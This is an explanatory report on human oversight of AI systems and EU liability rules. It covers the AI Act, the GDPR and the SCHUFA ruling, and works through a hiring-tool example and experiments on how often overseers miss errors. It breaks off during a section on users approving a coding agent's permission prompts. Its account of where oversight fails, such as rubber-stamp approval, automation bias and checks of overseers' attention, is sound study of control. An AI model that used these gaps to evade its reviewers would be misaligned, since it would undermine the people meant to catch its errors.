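# Human oversight of AI systems across their lifecycle and the allocation of legal liability

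## What human oversight and liability mean

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of watching what the system does and stepping in to reduce the risk of harm. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm they have suffered. Oversight and liability both depend on control. An overseer can prevent a harm only if she can see it and has some means of stopping it, and a law that makes a company pay for a harm usually assumes the company could have done something about it.

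Makers of most products have little control over them after the sale, and the products stay largely the same. AI systems often keep changing because suppliers update them and customers adjust them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition allows for systems that keep adapting after release. The law has mostly fixed responsibility at the moment of sale, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from applying that approach to systems that change afterwards.

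### One hiring tool from design to retirement

The OECD lists seven phases in the life of an AI system: planning and design, collecting data, building the model, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* has three phases: discover, operate, and retire. In both versions the phases can repeat, and the OECD adds that the decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is running.

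*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that evaluates job applicants from videos they record of themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and a second, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. The scores can then be used to rank the applicants. The tool is known to produce bad transcripts when the audio is poor, and worse ones when the speaker is also not a native English speaker. A bad transcript can lower an applicant's score.

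Suppose a software company sells this tool to a retailer. Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the software company is the provider, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, because it uses the system professionally. Product liability law uses a separate term, manufacturer, for anyone who makes a product, has it made, or presents themselves as its maker. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, so the software company is also the manufacturer. A retailer that built the tool for itself would be provider, deployer and manufacturer.

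During design, the software company has nearly all the control. It decides what the tool is for and writes that down in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The EU AI Act's term for this documented use is the "intended purpose". The company can also drop the project at little expense at this stage.

During development, the engineers choose the 1,000 past applicants, train the scoring module and test it. They can find out whether non-native speakers get lower scores before any real applicant loses an interview because of it. If so, they can retrain the module, and their managers can refuse to release it.

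The retailer becomes involved when the tool is released. The EU treats hiring as a high-risk use, so the tool must first pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Before signing a contract, the retailer can ask for test results, run a trial or decline to buy. After that, it mostly has to accept the model as it is.

Once the tool is in use, control is divided among several parties. The hiring manager can ignore any one applicant's score, and her employer can stop using the tool, but neither can repair the transcription module. The software company can, but it never meets the applicants and may not see the interviews. If the tool runs on the software company's servers, though, the company can change it or switch it off for every customer at once.

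Either the software company or the retailer can modify the system. The company may release a new transcription model overnight. The retailer may retrain the scoring module on data about its own staff. It may also change the system's purpose without changing any code, by using a tool meant for choosing shop assistants to choose accountants.

The retailer can retire the tool by ending its own use, and the software company can do so by stopping sales or disabling the copies its customers already have. The EU AI Act distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, from a recall, which takes a system back from deployers or disables it. Someone also has to keep the records, because a rejected applicant may bring a claim after the tool is retired.

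### Monitoring, intervention and whether harm falls

Gaube and colleagues propose a definition of human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define oversight as monitoring and intervention that make harm less likely or less severe. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour and outputs with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention means acting on the results, for example by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone else or retraining the model. The work must also be deliberate, meaning that an organisation has given somebody the job and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a strange score is not exercising oversight.

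Oversight reduces harm most easily when a person takes over from a system that has clearly failed, as when a hiring manager watches a video herself because the transcript is gibberish. Catching a plausible score that is wrong takes more skill. It is hardest for the person and the tool together to do better than either alone, because the manager must override the bad scores without also overriding accurate ones on a hunch, which adds harm.

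Data protection law similarly distinguishes real from nominal human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes European guidelines under which a decision still counts as based solely on automated processing if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

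In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning she can take some action that would make a difference. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to see the risk and choose the right action. She needs self-control, which fatigue or boredom can take away. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three together are enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens. How much causal power she needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

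Organisations have failed on each of these points except, perhaps, the third. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, collected cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. Between 2014 and 2019, job-centre advisers in Poland could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories. But they had heavy workloads and little training, they could not easily assess the system's outputs, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

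The EDPS classifies Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, as a problem of staff intentions because staff could have reviewed the notices but had targets that rewarded volume. This classification seems to slightly understate the responsibility of the managers who set the targets.

### Three layers of oversight

The overseer described so far is one person looking at one output. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight usually needs at least three layers, and their hiring example shows why.

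Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Here, the hiring manager uses a warning tool that tracks audio quality and the share of words transcribed incorrectly. If a warning looks serious, she ignores the score and assesses the applicant herself. Systemic oversight deals with patterns. A technician monitors a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures, including shifts in the scores of different groups of applicants, and can stop the scoring module. Compliance oversight deals with legal and contractual obligations. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is really a fairness problem, and can also stop the module and propose a fix.

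The EDPS concentrates on the real-time layer because it considers this the last chance to intervene before an output takes effect. That seems right for a self-driving car but only partly right for the hiring tool, where the worst failure may be invisible in any single case. A manager listening to one recording can hear that it is crackly, but not that non-native speakers as a group are scoring lower than they should. The technician who can see that pattern may never watch an interview.

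Checking every output is not much of a substitute. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that grades student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They also wanted a clearer idea of what their job was. The study was a small set of design workshops, so it shows how the task felt but doesn't measure how many errors people miss.

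With several layers of oversight, each overseer may also assume that another is dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two of the designated overseers when they wrote down the roles in the hiring example. They also gave the hiring manager power to ignore the tool but not to stop it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further, recommending that people who supervise such systems have authority to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. It also recommends against using oversight to compensate for poor design. A system that needs frequent human correction to work properly should stay out of use until its design is fixed.

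### Four legal tools and what each requires

When oversight fails, the law has four main tools. They differ in who can use them and in what that party has to prove.

| Legal tool | Who brings the case | What they must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory duty | A public authority | A company broke a rule, often whether or not anyone suffered harm | A fine, or an order to correct or stop the system |
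| Strict liability (here, for defective products in the EU) | The injured person | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link between them | Compensation |
| Fault-based liability | The injured person | Carelessness or intent, damage, and a causal link | Compensation |
| Contract | A party to the contract | A broken promise and, for damages, a resulting loss | Compensation or another agreed remedy |

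An applicant whom the retailer rejected because the tool garbled her answers can complain to a regulator. The complaint may get the tool fixed, but any fine would not go to her. Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, treats proceedings before a supervisory authority and liability claims as separate remedies. *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises the AI Act for offering individuals little redress. A companion proposal on AI liability was supposed to fill that gap, but the European Commission withdrew it, which leaves product liability as an alternative.

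Product liability is strict, so she wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But the European Union's directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover the loss of a job or discrimination as such, so someone injured by a defective surgical robot is much better placed to claim compensation than she is.

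A fault-based claim can reach further, but she would have to show that someone was at fault, for example that the software company never tested the tool on accented speech or that the retailer ignored warnings about it. The companies hold the evidence for either. A regulatory duty can sometimes help her. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* explains that in German law, breach of a public rule can support a private claim if the rule is meant at least partly to protect individuals like the claimant. Discrimination law, which has its own rules of proof, may give her a further claim against the retailer.

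Contract law is unlikely to help her against the software company, because she has no contract with it. The retailer does, and can sue if the tool falls short of what the software company promised. Companies also use contracts to decide in advance which of them will bear a loss. Under the European Union's directive, they can't use a contract to limit the injured person's claim. But a company that has compensated her can seek recourse, meaning repayment, from others who are liable for the same damage.

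### Knowledge, power and payment in different hands

The software company's engineers know that poor audio and accented English spoil the transcripts, while the hiring manager can set a score aside in time to help. Who pays depends on the claim. A product liability claim would fall on the software company and a discrimination claim on the retailer, but the contract between them may then shift the cost, perhaps to an insurer. The party that knows about the problem, the party that can act on it and the party that pays can easily be three different parties. In the worst case, nobody had both enough knowledge and enough power to deserve the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

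An update can make an overseer's knowledge out of date. Suppose the new transcription model copes well with accents but badly with background noise. The manager has the same power as before, but she learned to watch for accents, and perhaps nobody has told her about the change. The EDPS checklist warns of this problem and asks organisations to re-evaluate their oversight arrangements whenever the system changes.

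Legal roles can also change. Under Recital 84 of the EU AI Act, a distributor or another company in the chain can count as the provider under specific conditions. Under the European Union's directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A retailer that retrains the scoring module may therefore become a manufacturer as well as a customer. The original manufacturer can also remain responsible after the sale, because the directive treats the product as within its control while it can still supply updates.

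*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, argues for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator identified in advance as responsible. Claimants would know whom to sue, but the operator would still depend on the engineers' test results and the hiring manager's attention to prevent the next case.

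## Oversight duties from design to daily use

The EU AI Act gives duties to the provider of a high-risk system during design and to the deployer during use. Before the system is used, the provider has to write instructions so that the deployer's staff learn what the engineers know. Hiring tools won't have to comply until 2 December 2027, because legislators postponed these rules in 2026. For now, the main EU rule on human involvement in hiring decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

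The applicant-ranking tool is high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III of the Act covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). The tool remains high-risk even if the retailer leaves the final choice to a manager. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because the system's purpose stays the same. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so the software company couldn't split off the transcription module and present it as a harmless dictation aid.

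### Risk management during design

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, adopts measures against them and tests the result. It repeats the analysis as evidence arrives from use.

The process has to cover misuse as well as proper use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, if the software company's instructions require a person to look at every application, a retailer that rejects everyone who scores below 60 percent without looking at their applications is misusing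 the tool in a way the company should have foreseen.

Article 9 also ranks the possible measures. The provider should remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. For risks that remain, it should add controls and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In the hiring tool, retraining the transcription module on accented speech would be the design measure, and a warning about poor audio would be a control. The provider would also train hiring managers.

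Human oversight mostly counts as a control. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes it as an external risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management. The ranking matters in practice because a warning light costs much less than new training data, and a company under pressure will be tempted to install the light and treat the risk as managed.

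### Who puts the oversight measures in place

Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, has the same wording as the 2024 original, so the recent amendments changed when the article applies but not its content.

Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before release, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

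The software company could build an audio-quality warning into the hiring tool, hide the score when the transcript is unreliable, and block rejection emails until somebody has opened the application. It could leave other measures to the retailer, such as having a second recruiter listen to a sample of rejected applicants each month or limiting how many applications one manager reviews in a day.

The provider chooses the measures in both cases, even though the deployer has to staff some of them. This makes sense because the provider knows the system best. But the provider can also hand over work that the deployer may do badly, and it has a commercial reason to do so, since it doesn't pay the deployer's recruiters.

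### The five capabilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some are much more demanding than others.

**Understanding and monitoring.** Overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The hiring manager needs to know that bad audio produces bad transcripts, and she needs a way to notice when this happens. The article refers to overseers in the plural, which seems to leave room for a technician to monitor the group statistics while she watches the interviews.

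Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. VDE summarises this as prevention of automation bias, but the wording of the law is weaker. A company could plausibly satisfy it with a training module and an on-screen notice, even though people who know about automation bias can still be affected by it.

**Interpretation.** Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the tools and methods available. A fit score of 62 percent reflects how an applicant compares with patterns in 1,000 earlier applications. If the retailer's earlier recruiters preferred a certain kind of person, the score will partly reflect that preference. An interface that shows only the number makes it easy to mistake the score for a 62 percent chance that the applicant will do well in the job.

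**Declining, disregarding, overriding and reversing.** In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a manager might decline to use the hiring tool for an applicant with a speech impairment and interview the applicant in person. She disregards a score if she leaves it in the file but gives it no weight. She overrides a score if she enters her own assessment, which the tool must then use for the shortlist, or the override has no effect.

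Reversing an output means undoing something that has already taken effect, for example by putting a rejected applicant back into the process. That is possible for perhaps a week or two, but not once someone else has the job. The power to reverse an output is therefore useful only if the overseer has enough time to use it before then.

Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The state must be safe because stopping a system can also do harm. If a doctor's only option were to cut off an automated insulin pump, the patient might go without insulin.

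Like a machine with moving parts, a hiring tool needs a safe state for when it is stopped. Suppose a technician stops the scoring module after 300 of 500 applicants. If the software gives the remaining 200 a blank score and sorts them to the bottom of the list, the stop harms applicants it was meant to protect. A safer design would withdraw the whole ranking, hold all rejection emails, keep the recordings and pass the applications to human reviewers.

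### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification. Such a system might compare faces from a railway station camera with a database and suggest who somebody is, typically at a distance and without that person's active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

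Most of this rule's value comes from requiring the two people to check "separately". Two people who compare the same pair of photographs independently will sometimes disagree, and the disagreement is useful. A second opinion is less useful if the person giving it can see that a colleague has already clicked "confirm".

The rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border guards are among the most likely users of this technology. Their mistakes can lead to a wrongful arrest or a refusal of entry. Whether the rule applies in those settings depends largely on what each country's legislature decides.

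The hiring tool falls outside the rule. Even if it compared an applicant's face with the photograph on her identity card, this would be biometric verification, a one-to-one check, rather than a search for her identity in a database.

### Instructions, assessment and the deployer's staff

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, its performance for specific groups where appropriate, and the oversight measures. For the hiring tool, useful instructions would state how much the error rate rises below a certain audio quality, how much further it rises for non-native speakers, and at what point the manager should ignore the score, rather than just that "audio quality may affect results".

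Before release, the provider carries out the conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover data quality, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and security as well as human oversight. The technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures.

For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself, with no outside review before the tool goes on sale. For biometric systems, an independent assessor, known as a notified body, may have to take part, depending on whether the provider has followed the official standards. So the company that sells the hiring tool also decides whether a manager can effectively oversee it, before any retailer has assigned a manager. The company can test whether the override button works, but not whether a particular shop will give anyone time to press it.

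Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also keep logs and report incidents.

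For the retailer, authority would mean that the hiring manager can invite a low-scoring applicant to an interview without asking the regional office. Competence would mean that she has seen some bad transcripts and can recognise them. Support is probably the hardest to provide, because it includes time. The Polish job-centre advisers had formal authority but little competence or support.

The Act separately requires companies to promote AI literacy among their staff, but legislators softened this duty in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, Article 4 now requires measures to support literacy but no longer requires that each person reach a sufficient level. Article 26 sets a stricter competence requirement for the smaller group of people who oversee a high-risk system.

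The retailer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Article 86 also gives them the right to ask the retailer for a meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. The retailer can give a good explanation only if the software company has given it good instructions, as Article 13 requires.

### What the draft standard and Spain's guidance add

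The Act describes what overseers must be able to do and leaves much of the engineering detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request, and the Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the requested subjects. Once the Commission has published the reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the matching legal requirement unless evidence shows otherwise.

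For a long time, the plan was for one document, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE still described it that way in February 2026, but the standards bodies have since split it up. Part 1, which they sent out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now has the subtitle "Logging". Human oversight has moved to a new Part 3, the draft standard prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute published this draft in August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October.

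Article 14 has no harmonised standard yet. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December, the first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems under Article 17. Following it gives a software company good evidence that its internal procedures are in order, but no presumption that a hiring manager can oversee its product.

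The draft of Part 3 covers several matters that the Act leaves open. One section covers reaction time, the time a person has to step in before harm occurs, and another covers what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the hiring tool, a warning about crackly audio would be an alert, and a monthly check of rejected applicants would be a retrospective review.

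The draft also has sections on overload, on limits to the risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures, and on testing for automation bias as well as raising awareness of it. If the final version keeps these sections, they would address the two weakest points in Article 14: providers can pass work to deployers, and overseers need only remain aware of their own bias. For biometric systems, the draft covers ways to keep reviewers independent and to block identifications that nobody has reviewed.

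CEN and CENELEC have been trying to speed up their late AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. They would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Standards would come out sooner, but may contain flaws that experts had already found during the enquiry.

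In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request seems reasonable, because a presumption of conformity gives a technical committee considerable influence over what a law on fundamental rights means in practice.

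While companies wait, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a practical guide to Article 14, written as part of a pilot scheme with companies. The guide isn't legally binding. It works through two invented cases, a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments to families.

Its most interesting suggestion is a forced-error mode, a function the provider builds in to produce some wrong outputs deliberately so that the deployer can check whether its staff notice. For the insulin pump, the system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should mark it as wrong and enter the correct one. The retailer could do the same with a strong interview and a garbled transcript. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because planted errors in a live system could cause real ones. The restriction is sensible, but managers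 who know they're in a test will probably pay more attention than they do in their daily work.

The guide also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who can reverse an action after the system has taken it by itself. It generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volumes, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. Under this approach, the hiring manager would approve each rejection before the email goes out.

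That recommendation is easier to accept for an insulin dose than for 5,000 job applications. Many participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops found this kind of one-by-one checking ineffective. A manager with only seconds for each application might approve everything, and the retailer would have a record of human validation even though the manager had checked very little. Sampling and alerts may catch more errors per hour, but they leave some rejected applicants with no human reader.

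With either approach, the system should also record both the action it proposed and the action the person took, so that the retailer can see whether its managers ever disagree with the tool. Every system should also have a way to shut it down immediately and a continuity plan that lets the work carry on without it. For the retailer, that plan could be as simple as a list of people who will read applications by hand.

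### Oversight inside the companies that build general-purpose models

The software company may not have built its own model. Punzi and colleagues studied a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model to help read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of practical questions.

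Punzi and colleagues found that the company legally responsible for the finished hiring system may lack information about the model inside it. This company assembles the system and sells it under its own name. It needs evidence about the model, such as how its developer trained and tested it, but the developer may treat this as a trade secret. Even an open model's workings can be hard to interpret. Punzi and colleagues argue that the missing information also makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system, and that the applicant bears the consequences.

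The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms to public health, safety or society.

Commitment 8 of the Code is about who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses its three measures. Measure 8.1 requires the company to define and allocate four responsibilities:

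- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. This is a job for the board or a committee of it.
- **Risk ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It falls to executives such as the head of research or of product.
- **Risk support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking on their work. A chief risk officer might do this, and should not also run the research or product development that creates the risk.
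- **Risk assurance** means giving the board an independent view of whether the whole arrangement is adequate, for example through internal audit and, where appropriate, outside reviewers.

The separation is meant to address a conflict of interest. An executive whose bonus depends on a March launch is badly placed to judge whether the model will be safe to release by then. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The company must describe the allocation in its safety and security framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk.

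Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight fit this setting quite well. Information and resources give the responsible people knowledge and power, while separate reporting lines protect their intentions. But none of these people looks at an applicant's score. Commitment 8 can make a company less likely to release a dangerous model, but does very little for a retailer that needs to know how well the model transcribes speech in a Polish accent.

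### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR addresses oversight from the perspective of the person affected. It applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A job rejection would normally have such an effect.

If all three hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

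Much therefore depends on how "solely" is interpreted. The European guidelines that the Spanish data protection authority quotes don't count routine sign-off as human involvement. They also require a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who sees only the fit score, with no recording or transcript, would struggle to meet that standard, however conscientious she was.

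The EU Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision.

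The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could then avoid Article 22 because it made no decision, and the borrower would have to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't know how the score worked.

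Under the judgment, having a human at the end of a process doesn't automatically take it outside Article 22. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the tool ranks them, and the hiring manager carefully reviews the top 20. She has made a real decision about those 20, but the ranking ruled out the other 380, who could argue that the tool alone decided about them.

The court didn't explain how strongly someone has to draw on a score, and its case involved near-automatic refusal. A manager who overrules the tool in a quarter of cases is in a much better position than one who never does, but the exact threshold is unclear. The ruling may also apply differently to software suppliers, because SCHUFA was an independent company that scored people for its own purposes. If a supplier handles applicants' data only on the retailer's instructions, the decision would probably be the retailer's.

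The retailer might be able to rely on the contract exception. The European guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without an automated first sift. The retailer would struggle to make that argument with 400 applications. Consent is also a weak basis, because an applicant who fears losing her chance at the job can't easily refuse.

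Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what the overseer is able to do, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what she does in practice. A tool with an override function could comply with Article 14, and the retailer could still breach Article 22 because nobody used the function. The AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the retailer will have to satisfy both.

Reform of Article 22 is pending. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would make things considerably easier for the retailer with 400 applicants. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that talks can begin only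 once the European Parliament has adopted its own position. Until the talks conclude, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of those rules would have started to apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics. They apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

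According to the regulation's recitals, the rollout was delayed because the harmonised standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, told reporters the aim was to have standards and guidelines ready before the duties begin, and that she denied the EU was backing away from its rules.

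*Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026) describes the Commission's original proposal, under which the start date of the duties depended on when the Commission confirmed that enough support was in place. The duties would have begun six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for products, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Legislators dropped this mechanism and kept fixed dates. Companies now know when to be ready, but if the human oversight standard is still unfinished in December 2027, they'll have to comply without it.

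Critics oppose the delay for opposing reasons. One group objects to its effect on older systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply in 2030 regardless. This exemption was in the original Act, but with a later start date it covers many more systems.

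Soares (2026) reports in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems reaching the market before 2 December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely unless somebody substantially alters them. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave hiring tools as an example. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this gives companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. The recitals make the problem somewhat bigger because, according to Legal 500, they apply the test to each type and model. This suggests that the software company could keep selling new copies of an old, unchanged tool.

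Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, legislators gave themselves more time, but companies will face the same excessive duties a little later.

The case for some delay looks fairly strong. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of* cites the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who considered the original deadline practically impossible to meet, and the human oversight standard was still a draft when that deadline passed. The exemption for older systems is harder to defend, because software companies redesign their products all the time. Product rules often spare goods already on the market because manufacturers can't redesign them after sale. Exempting older AI systems gives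 companies a reason to avoid significant changes to an old hiring tool, including changes that would make it easier to oversee.

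## How often human overseers catch errors

Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that a trained person with the right tools can catch a system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people wrong or biased AI outputs and counting how many they corrected. In several of these experiments, most people missed most of the errors. A reviewer can also do harm by overruling correct outputs, so her detection rate alone doesn't show whether she helps.

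### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment that closely resembles the hiring tool case. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 528 people to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

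Each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between two applicants 12 times in the summer of 2023. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic AI. The researchers told the group advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

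Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants kept acting on their own preferences.

Participants often overruled the AI, however. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The participants still passed on the AI's discrimination, and a manager who often overrules a hiring tool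 may look diligent while doing the same.

The task was artificial, and participants earned nothing for being fair, though real recruiters may have similar incentives. The 13 participants interviewed afterward tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic needed prompts that they ought to refuse.

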